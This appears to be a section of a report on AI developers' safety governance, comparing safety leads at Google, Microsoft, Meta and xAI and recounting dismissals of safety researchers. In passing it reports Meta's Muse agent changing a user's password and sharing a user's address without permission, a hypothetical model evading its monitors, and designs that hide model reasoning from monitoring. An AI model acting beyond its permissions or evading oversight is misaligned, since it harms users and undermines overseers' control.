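Critics also complained that the trust was slow to use its power. It chose its first director, Jay Kreps, in 2024. Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025) reports that the trust appointed Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, in May 2025, and that Shah praised his leadership, philanthropy and commitment to dealing with AI's effects on society. By then the trust had apparently been entitled to choose a majority for some months. Anthropic does not appear to have replied to this complaint in detail. The trustees may have been looking for the right people, since a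 bad director can do more harm than an empty seat. But for much of Kaplan's time as officer, the directors above him mostly owed their seats to founders and investors.

By late 2026 the complaint about delay had become much weaker. The prospectus confirms the trust's right to a majority of the board seats, and Hastings has become the board's lead independent director. The founders' new voting power has also changed the argument about shareholders. Outside investors will have at most 49.9% of the votes on general matters. If changes to the trust count as a general matter, investors could not make them without the founders, but the founders would need few allies, or none if a simple majority were enough.

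Anthropic has also made provisions in case the Class T shares cease to exist or pass to someone else. It told investors that such provisions "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change" and that directors would still have to respect the company's public benefit purpose. The protection the trust can offer a future officer therefore depends partly on whether the seven founders continue to want it, and Kaplan has one of their seven votes.

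## Safety leads at Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Anthropic requires a named officer to approve its main safety decisions alongside the chief executive. Google leaves such decisions to an internal forum, Microsoft to a few executives, and Meta to the executive who also builds its models. xAI has not named anyone. None of the other four companies appears to have disclosed who can dismiss its safety lead, whether the lead's bonus depends on releases, or which staff the lead can hire and dismiss. The table shows what is public on the other questions.

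| Question | Google DeepMind | Microsoft | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which post is closest to a safety lead? | Vice president of responsibility | Chief responsible AI officer | Director of Alignment and Risk | None named |
| Who appoints and rates the holder? | Not public | Not public | Not public, but presumably the Chief AI Officer | Not public |
| Who provides staff and computing power? | Not public | Not public | Chief AI Officer | Not public |
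| Who approves a release? | Launch Review forum | Executive officers or their delegates | Chief AI Officer | Not public |
| What does the board do? | Some directors sit on an advisory council | A committee oversees responsible AI policy | A new committee is to approve release criteria | Not public |

### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind, which develops Google's most capable models, describes two internal councils in *Responsibility & Safety*. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research, projects and collaborations against Google's published AI principles. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president of responsibility, chair it. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, leads the AGI Safety Council, which deals with extreme risks from more powerful systems.

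King is the closest of the three to a safety lead, since Ibrahim and Legg have much broader jobs, but she does not cover the whole company. *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026) presents Google's safety work, and King's co-author, Laurie Richardson, is Google's own vice president for trust and safety.

Google DeepMind does not appear to have published who the councils report to. Ibrahim and Legg presumably report to its chief executive, Demis Hassabis. If King reports to Ibrahim, her co-chair also rates her performance, and King may hesitate to disagree with Ibrahim in front of the other members.

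Neither council is known to have the final say on releases. According to Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2026), the Launch Review forum approves Google DeepMind's model releases. In the report, Google does not list the forum's members or explain who can overrule it. King may sit on the forum or only advise it.

Google also has an AGI Futures Council of senior managers and directors of Alphabet, its parent company. It advises the board and management on long-term opportunities and risks, so some directors discuss AGI with the people developing it. But its subjects range from international standards to ambitious scientific projects, and it probably would not examine one worrying test result in the week before a launch.

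Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out how the company judges severe risks, such as a new model helping a small group make a chemical weapon. If a model reaches what Google DeepMind calls a critical capability level, staff build safeguards, test them and write a safety case. The company can release the model to the public only after "the appropriate governance function" agrees. Google DeepMind does not identify that function, although the Launch Review forum is the obvious candidate.

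Version 2.0 of the framework (Google DeepMind, 2025) gave the two safety councils as examples of the bodies that would approve the company's response when a model came close to a dangerous level. The current version names neither, though it has a new section on governance. The newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* is positive about the update as a whole but describes this section as thin. General wording lets the company reorganise its committees without rewriting the framework, but it also means that management could move a decision from a strict committee to a lenient one without outsiders knowing.

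Whoever decides at Google has a lot of discretion. They may consider that a competitor's model is just as capable and less well protected, which makes the added danger from Google's model smaller. They may also let a few trusted testers use a model before the company has fully assessed it. A safety lead who disagreed would be disputing a judgement rather than reporting a broken rule, and Google has published nothing that would protect the lead's job while they objected. Google removed one leader of its AI ethics research team in 2020 and the other in 2021.

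### Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer

Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, leads the Office of Responsible AI, which sets company-wide rules for developing and using AI. Under what Microsoft describes as a hub-and-spoke model, staff in the product and engineering groups put the rules into practice. Managers in those groups presumably rate these staff, so Crampton may have little influence over the careers of the people she relies on.

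Crampton, a vice president, is also well below the top of the company. In an account of its responsibilities for AI, Microsoft begins with the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and a board committee that oversees responsible AI along with environmental and social policy. Brad Smith, the president, and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, lead a Responsible AI Council of senior staff. Crampton signed the foreword to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) with Teresa Hutson, who holds the higher rank of corporate vice president. Crampton may report to Hutson, but a shared foreword is weak evidence of that.

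Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) has staff rate a model's dangerous abilities as low, medium, high or critical. A model is high-risk if, for example, it gives someone with a science degree meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. Staff must then add safeguards until the rating falls to medium or low. When they recommend release, they argue that the safeguards are adequate, the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and Microsoft can release the model securely.

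The "Executive Officers" responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision. They must also judge whether the staff made an honest attempt to find out everything the model could do. Microsoft does not name these officers in the framework, and the only task it gives Crampton by title is to review changes to its practices before the company adopts them. Her office may well write the recommendations, and she may be a delegate, but neither has been publicly confirmed.

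Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce. This is firmer than Anthropic's current policy, which requires delays only in certain competitive situations. An adviser without a veto could cite the promise, since executives who went ahead would have to claim that the safeguards worked. The promise is less useful for two of the five dangers Microsoft tracks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, because the company has not yet defined high or critical risk for them. If a model seemed to be evading its monitors, Crampton could not cite a threshold it had crossed.

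The framework applies only to advanced models that Microsoft builds and to other companies' models that it retrains heavily, using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training. A model that Microsoft buys from OpenAI and sells largely unchanged appears to fall only under Microsoft's general AI rules.

One clear strength of Crampton's position is that she is outside the teams that train the models, which puts her closer to the second line in Schuett's account than OpenAI's head of safety is. Microsoft also subjects the framework to independent internal audit, and the experts who decide whether to involve outside testers must be independent of the developers. Staff can report concerns anonymously. A product manager who ignored Crampton's rules could therefore be caught by people who do not answer to that manager, but the executives could still accept a risk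 that Crampton thought too high.

### Meta's director and Chief AI Officer

In late 2023 Meta broke up its separate Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to groups working on generative AI products. They could then influence products earlier, but they reported to managers who were responsible for launching products.

Meta later began to automate its risk reviews, which check new features for harm before launch. NPR reported in May 2025 that internal documents described plans to automate up to 90% of them. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an immediate decision. Meta said people would still examine new and complex problems. Automation removes the pressure a human reviewer may feel over their bonus. But the product team supplies the answers, and an experienced reviewer might have noticed what the team left out.

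Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published in April 2026, sets new rules for the company's most advanced models. An earlier version referred to "senior decision-makers" without identifying them, but the new one assigns the main decisions to a Chief AI Officer and a Director of Alignment and Risk. The director, whom the framework does not name, carries out the risk assessments, writes the reports on each model and prepares updates to the framework.

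Before Meta adds safeguards to a model, the Chief AI Officer and the director together rate its risk as moderate or lower, high, or critical. The rating determines which safeguards the model must have. Meta does not explain what happens if the two disagree, so the director might be able to delay a release by refusing to sign a rating that is too low.

The director has less power at the end of the process. Under one passage in the framework, the Chief AI Officer "or" the director decides whether to ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the model. Under another, every deployment needs the Chief AI Officer's approval. So the director can probably demand more work, but cannot release a model alone or stop the Chief AI Officer from releasing it.

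Alexandr Wang is Meta's Chief AI Officer and leads Meta Superintelligence Labs (Meta, *Alexandr Wang*). He is responsible for building the models, supervises the person who assesses their dangers, and approves the result. OpenAI's vice president of research and safety has a similar conflict of interest, but Wang also has formal authority over releases.

Meta makes an unusually clear promise about resources by requiring Wang to give the director enough people, money and computing power for "state-of-the-art risk mitigation and assessment." Unlike OpenAI's promise to Superalignment, it contains no figure that outsiders could check, so Wang can decide what is enough. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) reports that three founders of an AI security company joined his laboratories in June. They should make the safety work better informed, but they now work for the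 organisation whose models they are meant to secure.

In April, Meta was still developing a procedure that will let employees anonymously report suspected breaches of the framework. All reports ultimately go to Wang, the director and an internal governance team. Wang would therefore see any complaint about himself, and the person who made it would have to trust Meta's promise of protection from retaliation. Anthropic's staff can take such a complaint to an executive who does not report to the officer concerned.

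### Who delayed Muse

Muse is an AI agent that operates apps and software for its users. *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, September 2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, wrote in a post that the company had held Muse back for several months for safety tests and security reviews. It is unclear who proposed the delay. The director may have insisted on it, or Wang or Zuckerberg may have thought the product too unreliable to sell.

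The evidence about who ended the delay is better. The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to pull the trigger on Meta’s AI agent* describes an August meeting between Zuckerberg, Wang and Nat Friedman, the head of AI product. Instinct, a 14-person startup, had released a similar agent that was becoming popular. Three people with knowledge of the meeting said Zuckerberg called Muse ready for release despite the risks. Two of them said Wang and Friedman knew of worrying results in recent tests, including one in which Muse had changed a user's password without permission. Meta released Muse on 8 September. A spokesperson disputed that pressure from Instinct had driven the decision and pointed to the earlier delay.

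Zuckerberg may not have broken any of Meta's rules, because the framework covers catastrophes such as chemical attacks, not changed passwords. Muse has also had few known accidents since its release, although it did give a user's address to a seller without permission. But the account of the meeting does not mention the director, and if it is accurate, Zuckerberg made a decision most like those the framework gives to Wang.

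In August, Zuckerberg also pledged to open a version of Muse Spark, the model that Meta released in April. Meta had declined to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because of safety concerns, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and strip out its safeguards. Meta could withdraw Muse if it caused trouble, but it could not recall published weights, so a safety lead would have to object before publication. It is unclear whether the director had assessed that version before Zuckerberg made his pledge.

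### xAI's risk owners

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and is now part of the rocket company SpaceX, has published three versions of its safety framework in less than a year. In the latest, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), the company assigns "risk owners" to reduce particular risks and watch for serious incidents. It does not identify them or give their rank, and it does not explain who appoints them or whether they can stop anything.

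The rest of the framework is no more specific about who makes decisions. xAI promises to release a model only if the risks are "determined to be acceptable," and it may temporarily shut down a system that becomes too dangerous, but it does not say who would make either decision. The governance section consists of two sentences about internal structures and legal reviews.

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 included quantitative thresholds for the safety of its models. The June 2026 version refers to thresholds but gives no figures, and the final decision now rests on "an overall judgment." A risk owner who finds a bad result can no longer point to a number in the framework and would need to know who makes that judgment.

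Little is documented about turnover among xAI's safety staff. CNN reported in January 2026 that three members of an already small safety team, including the head of product safety, had announced within a few weeks that they were leaving. They gave no reasons, and it is unclear who replaced them. Because the team was so small, their departures may have removed much of the knowledge a safety lead would need.

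Outsiders have judged xAI harshly. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI policy adviser who co-founded a group that presses AI developers on safety, told Wired that xAI's safety practices were the worst "nearly across the board." The group was campaigning ahead of SpaceX's planned public share sale. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lowered xAI from fourth place to seventh. xAI may have a capable safety lead whom it has chosen not to name, but that person could not draw on public expectations for support in a dispute.

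### Founders who control the votes

In August 2026 Zuckerberg announced that an independent committee of Meta's board would approve the safety criteria for model releases and audit whether releases met them, the newsletter Sources reported. This could strengthen the director, who could cite a standard that Wang did not write. But neither Sources nor Axios' *Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control* (2026) mentions the committee having the power to block an individual release or any say over the director's appointment or terms.

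Zuckerberg also controls who sits on Meta's board. He owns 13% of the company but has 61% of the votes, according to a headline in Fortune, so he can remove a director even if every other shareholder votes against him. Altman cannot vote Zico Kolter off OpenAI's safety committee, but Zuckerberg can in effect replace any member of Meta's, so Meta's committee can restrain him only as far as he is willing to accept.

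The committee could still be of some use. An independent director who resigned over a dangerous release would embarrass Meta and alert regulators. By Adams and Ferreira's reasoning, Zuckerberg may also keep the committee well informed, because he has little reason to fear that it will take over a decision, though it has less power to act on what it learns.

xAI has published no board safeguard. Elon Musk founded both xAI and SpaceX and has long held most of SpaceX's votes, so a safety committee of SpaceX directors would depend on him much as Meta's depends on Zuckerberg. Investors may provide a different check. *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks* (Swift, 2026) describes a filing in which SpaceX had to disclose legal and regulatory risks connected with Grok. Musk cannot use his votes to remove the duty not to mislead investors, but SpaceX can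 meet that duty by disclosing a danger without reducing it.

### Committees and single officers

A chief executive can remove a troublesome officer with one reassignment, as OpenAI did with Aleksander Madry. Removing a whole council is harder because its members hold senior posts of their own, and colleagues would notice several of them leaving at once. A member who objects may also have allies, and if the council keeps its discussions private, the chief executive may not learn who objected first.

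The drawback of a council is that each member can leave the objection to someone else, which game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that anyone who raises a danger loses some goodwill, and that each person values having the danger raised four times as much as that goodwill. An officer acting alone would always speak up, because nobody else will. On a council of five whose members all reason alike, each speaks up only about 29% of the time, and there is an 18% chance that nobody does.

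These figures are based on the assumption that an officer risks no more by objecting than a council member does. An officer who could lose their job and unvested shares might care more about that loss than about raising the danger, in which case they would stay silent every time. The council would then be much safer, with an 82% chance that somebody speaks. A single officer is the better choice only if they have enough protection to be willing to object. Neither Meta's director nor Crampton is known to have such protection.

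Council members also have other work, as Ibrahim does in running a laboratory. A member who has read half the test results will tend to accept the research team's summary. A full-time officer has time to read everything and can follow a problem from one model to the next.

Investigators can more easily establish what one officer did than what each member of a committee did. After an accident, they could ask Crampton what she had advised, but each member of Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum could truthfully answer that the forum had decided. An officer's absence is also more conspicuous. Journalists noticed when OpenAI's head of preparedness moved to another job, but a council could stop meeting for six months without anyone outside the company knowing.

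Management can weaken a council without dismissing anyone, by adding friendlier members or sending difficult cases elsewhere. A developer could guard against this by publishing the membership and recording how each person voted. It could also combine the two designs by letting a full-time officer place a hold that the council can lift only by a recorded vote. The officer would then be clearly responsible for speaking up, and the chief executive would need several people to go on record in favor of proceeding.

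## Dismissals of safety and ethics staff at Google, OpenAI and xAI

AI developers publish little about who can dismiss their safety staff, so most of the evidence comes from people who publicly disputed their dismissals. Seven such people lost their jobs at Google, OpenAI and xAI between December 2020 and October 2026.

None of the seven was a safety lead. Two of them led a research team at Google, and the other five worked under someone else. Their cases are therefore more informative about whether a safety lead controls their own staff than about how secure the lead's own job is. If executives can remove evaluators against the lead's wishes, the lead may stay in the role without the people who find the problems.

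### Google's Ethical AI team

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell jointly led Google's Ethical AI team, which studied harms such as bias in AI systems. In late 2020 they were working with outside researchers on a paper about the risks of large language models, the type of model behind chatbots. Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google staff. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work and that she had submitted it for internal review too late. Gebru asked who had raised the objections. She also set conditions for staying and wrote that she would agree on a leaving date if Google could not meet them.

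In December Megan Kacholia, a vice president, replied that Google accepted Gebru's resignation with immediate effect. Kacholia said it was immediate because Gebru had sent a group of colleagues an email criticising Google's diversity efforts. Gebru said that she had not resigned and that Google had fired her. Her direct manager, Samy Bengio, wrote publicly that he was stunned and stood by her, so the decision was probably not his.

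Google locked Mitchell out of her account in January 2021 and dismissed her in February, after an inquiry of about five weeks. It accused her of breaking its code of conduct and security policies by moving confidential documents and colleagues' private data out of the company. According to press reports, she had used a program to search her messages for evidence that Google had mistreated Gebru. Mitchell said she was trying to raise concerns about race and gender inequality and about Gebru's dismissal. Both accounts could be true, because gathering evidence of mistreatment can involve breaking security rules.

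Thousands of Google employees and outside researchers signed a letter supporting Gebru. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, apologised for the doubts the episode had raised among staff and promised a review, but Google did not publish the findings. The day before it dismissed Mitchell, the company put another vice president, Marian Croak, in charge of its responsible AI teams. Dean then announced new procedures for sensitive departures, more staff to work on retention, and diversity goals in senior executives' performance reviews. None of these changes is known to have given the head of an ethics team a say in who is dismissed from it. Bengio resigned that April.

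### Leopold Aschenbrenner

In April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and accused him of leaking information. He replied that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

Aschenbrenner believes that OpenAI really dismissed him over a different document, a memo he had written on the need to protect its model weights and research secrets from spies, especially Chinese ones. In an interview that thezvi summarises in *OpenAI #8*, he said that he sent the memo to the board after a major security incident, and that OpenAI's human resources staff gave him an official warning for doing so and called his worry racist and unconstructive. When the company later interviewed him before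 his dismissal, it asked at length about his views on safety and his team's loyalty. He also says that someone at OpenAI told him the memo was why he was dismissed and not just warned. OpenAI later said that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure.

If Aschenbrenner's account is right, access to the board protected him very little, because managers below the board could punish him for using it. It is unclear whether the directors who received his memo reviewed his dismissal, or whether Sutskever and Leike agreed to it. Outsiders cannot judge the accusation that he leaked information, because neither side appears to have published the document he shared.

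### Devin Kim at xAI

Kim's dispute is apparently the only one of these to have reached a court. Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), which his lawyers filed in California in June, gives his side. Kim joined xAI as an engineer in April 2024, when it had about 30 employees, and at first reported to Elon Musk. In December 2024 xAI promoted him to lead a team building research tools, under co-founder Jimmy Ba. He moved to the safety team full-time in July 2025, after Grok publicly praised Hitler.

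Kim says he warned for months that Grok might help people make bombs or biological weapons and that it treated racial groups differently. He alleges that Ba once replied that "AI safety is useless". In August 2025 Kim sent a report on discrimination to xAI's legal department, and Ba received a copy. On Friday 12 September Kim briefed Musk on the work. He and Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, planned to demonstrate their findings the following week.

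According to Kim, Ba took him to an interview room on the Monday evening and told him that the safety project was "not working out". Kim phoned Hendrycks, who objected that there was no basis for the dismissal. Ba had Kim end the call, told him he was fired and left the room. Hendrycks argued with Ba again that night, then told Kim that Ba had kept changing his reason. Kim wrote to Musk asking for his job back but got no answer. He says most of the safety team later left.

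In this account, Hendrycks was the closest thing xAI had to a safety lead, and he could only object. Musk's views did not help Kim either. Kim says that Musk wanted proper safety testing and that Ba ignored his instructions. A founder's support for safety does little to protect safety staff if the founder lets a manager who disagrees dismiss them.

xAI may see all this differently. Ba might have thought the project was poor, or Kim unsuited to it. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that neither xAI nor SpaceX immediately responded to requests for comment. Hendrycks is not a neutral witness, because Kim had by then become president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Hendrycks co-founded. Kim is asking for damages for retaliation and wrongful dismissal, and he also claims that xAI wanted to stop his shares from vesting.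 No ruling, settlement or detailed defence appears to have become public by early December 2026.

### The leak inquiry at OpenAI

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang were researchers on OpenAI's safety and alignment teams. None seems to have run a team, but all three were well known in their field. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper on why developers should preserve their ability to monitor models' written reasoning. Wang and leaders from several AI developers were co-authors.

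The most detailed account of their dismissal is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. In the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies were discussing new designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing down fewer of its steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni and some colleagues wrote a similar proposal, which he discussed with a member of OpenAI's board and a senior executive. Balesni says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt and removed the company's secrets from the proposal before showing it to him.

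Korbak was the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the records. Korbak argued inside OpenAI that METR would not get enough access. According to OpenAI, Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to prevent outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up. In July, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a letter calling for pacing.

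On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more capable but revealed less of its thinking. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI was looking for the source. Its security investigators questioned the three researchers and others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see their messages to him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the researchers had set these messages to disappear.

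About a week later, OpenAI fired the three in separate meetings, all at 2 p.m. The Free Press Journal gives the date as 1 October. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies giving any to The Information.

The dispute is hard to settle because the messages were deleted, so investigators could not check them and the researchers could not use them to clear their names. A leaker would have good reason to delete messages, but so would a careful researcher worried about phone theft, and Korbak calls the practice a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. OpenAI says it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

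### What OpenAI told the three

OpenAI apparently gave each researcher a different explanation. In *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, a report by the US broadcaster NPR carried by KJZZ, Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Korbak says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR but put nothing in writing and would not say what he had done or when.

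Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She had once needed access to the inbox for her work and had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove that access. In September, she says, she opened a sensitive message by mistake, reported it immediately and did not share its contents. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves its objection unclear.

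OpenAI said in a public statement on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with outside evaluators. It also described a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. OpenAI has consistently denied that it fired anyone for raising concerns, but it has not disclosed which information it believes the three mishandled.

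OpenAI may have good reasons for saying so little. The details could reveal the secrets it wants to protect, expose the staff who helped the investigators, or harm the researchers' reputations. These reasons explain its public silence better than they explain why, according to the three researchers, it gave them nothing in writing. Balesni has invited OpenAI to write to them directly with any specific concerns, but its lawyers might advise against it because the researchers could publish the letter or use it in court.

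Another possibility, besides retaliation and justified dismissal, is that a flawed investigation punished the wrong people without anyone intending to silence them. Balesni said part of him hoped it was "just a badly executed investigation" by tired and suspicious people after a difficult summer.

### The open letter

On 8 October the three published a letter they had sent to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. Their three main requests, quoted by Thezvi, were that OpenAI go ahead with its plan to embed outside safety auditors, preserve the ability to monitor its most capable models, and let its safety researchers keep talking openly to researchers elsewhere. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

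These requests were modest and did not include reinstatement. Before the letter became public, an unnamed research leader at OpenAI wrote in a 7 October memo to staff that the company strongly agreed with the recommendations and did not dismiss employees for raising concerns. As thezvi points out, it was easy for OpenAI to agree, because no AI developer would announce that it opposed an open culture.

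The company announced its outside assessors in November, so it evidently did not use the dismissals as an excuse to abandon the whole plan. Its limits on some assessors' conversations with employees are clear, which is part of what the three researchers wanted, but they leave less room for the open dialogue the three also asked for.

None of the three appears to have sued OpenAI. California's attorney general sued the company on 16 November, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, but over the Hugging Face attack and its testing practices, not the dismissals. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state blames the attack on an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety. It also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information. OpenAI says that it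 has been transparent and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has. If the case continues, the state may request records of how OpenAI treated employees who gave warnings, possibly including records of the October inquiry.

### Whether anyone in charge of safety had a say

OpenAI has not named the person who decided to fire the three researchers. Its security team ran the inquiry, but it is unclear whether Glaese or Saachi Jain, the head of safety, approved the dismissals, objected to them or learned of them afterwards.

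Whether Glaese approved the dismissals matters because all the safety teams had reported to her since July. If she did, she was ruling on a researcher who had argued for more outside access than she apparently wanted to allow. Someone with no stake in that argument would have been a better judge, although her approval would not prove bad faith, since protecting the company's designs is a legitimate part of her job. If she did not approve them, the security team could remove safety researchers without the consent of the executive responsible for safety.

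It is also unclear whether OpenAI consulted Zico Kolter's safety committee. The committee's known powers do not cover personnel, so OpenAI may not have been required to. But the committee was overseeing the investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and two of the three people dismissed had worked on that investigation. They therefore knew a good deal about a subject on which the committee needed reliable information. The committee members presumably received the letter a week later, but they have not commented on it publicly.

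The other cases are not much clearer.

| Dismissed | Superior or adviser closest to the work | Known position on the dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Timnit Gebru | Samy Bengio, her manager | Publicly supported her |
| Margaret Mitchell | Bengio, then Marian Croak | Unclear |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | Unclear |
| Devin Kim | Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser | Objected without success, according to Kim |
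| Korbak, Balesni and Wang | Mia Glaese, and possibly Saachi Jain | Unclear |

In the two cases where the superior's or adviser's view is known, he opposed the dismissal but could not prevent it. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, especially since people who agree with a dismissal seldom say so publicly.

### Dismissing a lead and dismissing their staff

A company that dismisses its safety lead removes the person who might have objected to a release, and journalists, regulators and directors are likely to notice. A rule that only the board may dismiss the lead would address this directly, but it would not have protected any of the seven. A chief executive who could not dismiss the lead could still dismiss the lead's best evaluator, and might more easily explain this as ordinary discipline.

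Losing staff could seriously weaken the safety lead, whose real authority depends on knowledge that comes mostly from them. Evaluators who see that the lead cannot protect them may also start writing reports to please whoever can dismiss them.

Even so, giving the lead a veto over every dismissal in the safety team would be a mistake. A lead might protect a friend who had leaked secrets, or might be the leaker. Security investigators must be able to question a team without its manager's permission, and they often have to cut off a suspect's access within minutes.

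A company could meet that need by suspending people before dismissing them. Investigators would take the safety lead's laptop and passwords immediately, but the lead would stay on full pay. The lead would then have a week to put any objection on record, and a board committee would review the evidence before the dismissal took effect. Google took roughly five weeks between locking Mitchell out and dismissing her, so such a delay is practical. No one independent of Google's management is known to have reviewed the evidence in that time, and that review would be the main purpose of the delay.

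### Fear of speaking and the need for secrecy

In their letter, the three researchers wrote that the way OpenAI had communicated their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement at the company, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak later told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. Wang worried that employees would not tell auditors "what's really going on".

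The October dismissals could plausibly deter employees from speaking frankly to outside assessors. Suppose an employee has $1m of unvested shares and thinks a frank talk with an assessor carries a 1% chance of dismissal, an expected cost of $10,000. If the dismissals raise that estimate to 5%, the expected cost becomes $50,000, while the employee still gains nothing personally from the talk. If OpenAI had said that it fired Korbak for sending a particular kind of document, an employee with no intention of sending one could return to the 1% estimate. A vague explanation instead leads a cautious employee to avoid permitted conversations as well as forbidden ones.

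OpenAI does have secrets worth protecting. A competitor that learned how Astra works could copy it without paying for the research, and a careless one might leave out the safeguards. A safety researcher who gives away a design could therefore speed up the race that worries them. The Free Press Journal notes that the dismissals came weeks after the arrest of a man accused of bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms. Anthropic, too, excluded "model architectures" when it gave METR staff access much like that of its own employees, because it thought such designs were especially likely to leak. Aschenbrenner himself urged tighter security in his memo.

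Secrecy rules also affect safety staff more than most engineers, even when managers apply them evenly. An engineer who improves a product rarely needs to talk to outsiders about it, whereas Korbak's job was to talk to METR. Safety staff will therefore break such rules more often, by accident or otherwise, which gives managers who dislike their opinions more excuses to dismiss them. For the same reason, a series of dismissals among safety staff is weak evidence of retaliation unless one knows how the company treated other people who did the same things.

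That comparison would be some of the best evidence on OpenAI's motive. OpenAI's account would be more credible if it had previously dismissed product engineers for using disappearing messages with outsiders, while the researchers' account would be more credible if it had only warned them. It would also help to know whether investigators questioned everyone who knew the leaked details or mainly the company's critics, and whether the rules were in writing before the three supposedly broke them. The most direct proof would be a record of a specific secret that one of the three passed on without permission. An outside lawyer working for the safety committee could examine that record without making the secret public.

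Different evidence would show whether the dismissals frightened people. OpenAI told Axios that it had an anonymous "integrity hotline" (*OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). A fall in reports after October would be a warning sign, though it could also mean that there was less to report. Anonymous surveys before and after the dismissals would be better evidence. The outside assessors could also count how often employees bring them a problem, and how often the records reveal a problem that employees knew about but had not mentioned.

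The evidence so far is thin. Before his dismissal, Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and was glad the company allowed him to say so, which suggests it had tolerated open criticism for some time. But complaints of fear also predate these dismissals. Fortune reported in 2024 that Daniel Kokotajlo saw a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and blamed the growing influence of the company's communications and lobbying departments. So some of the caution Korbak describes may date from before October.

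Even if OpenAI had excellent grounds for all three dismissals, they may have frightened hundreds of employees who never saw the evidence. To reassure its staff, the company would need to publish clear rules on contact with outsiders and then take no action against employees who follow them, including those who keep criticising the company.

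## How AI developers value safety work in pay, promotion, staff and computing power

All safety employees have a salary and a performance review, and most need computing power, whereas few lose their jobs over a dispute. If a company rewards its safety staff less than the researchers they work alongside, ambitious people will avoid safety work, and the safety lead will have less influence in disputes about launches. Frontier developers publish very little about this. The public evidence consists of one job advertisement, a few surveys and some interview studies that predate the current race among AI developers.

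### Pay

The best-documented figure is the $555,000 a year that OpenAI offered its head of preparedness at the end of 2025. Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Is Prepared to Pay Someone $555,000* describes this as base salary, with equity on top. OpenAI did not say how much equity. Equity is often the larger part of a senior employee's pay there, so comparing salaries alone misses most of the difference in pay between two senior posts. The Wall Street Journal reported in the same month that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee, based on financial data the company had given investors. A few very large grants can raise this average, so a typical employee may receive much less.

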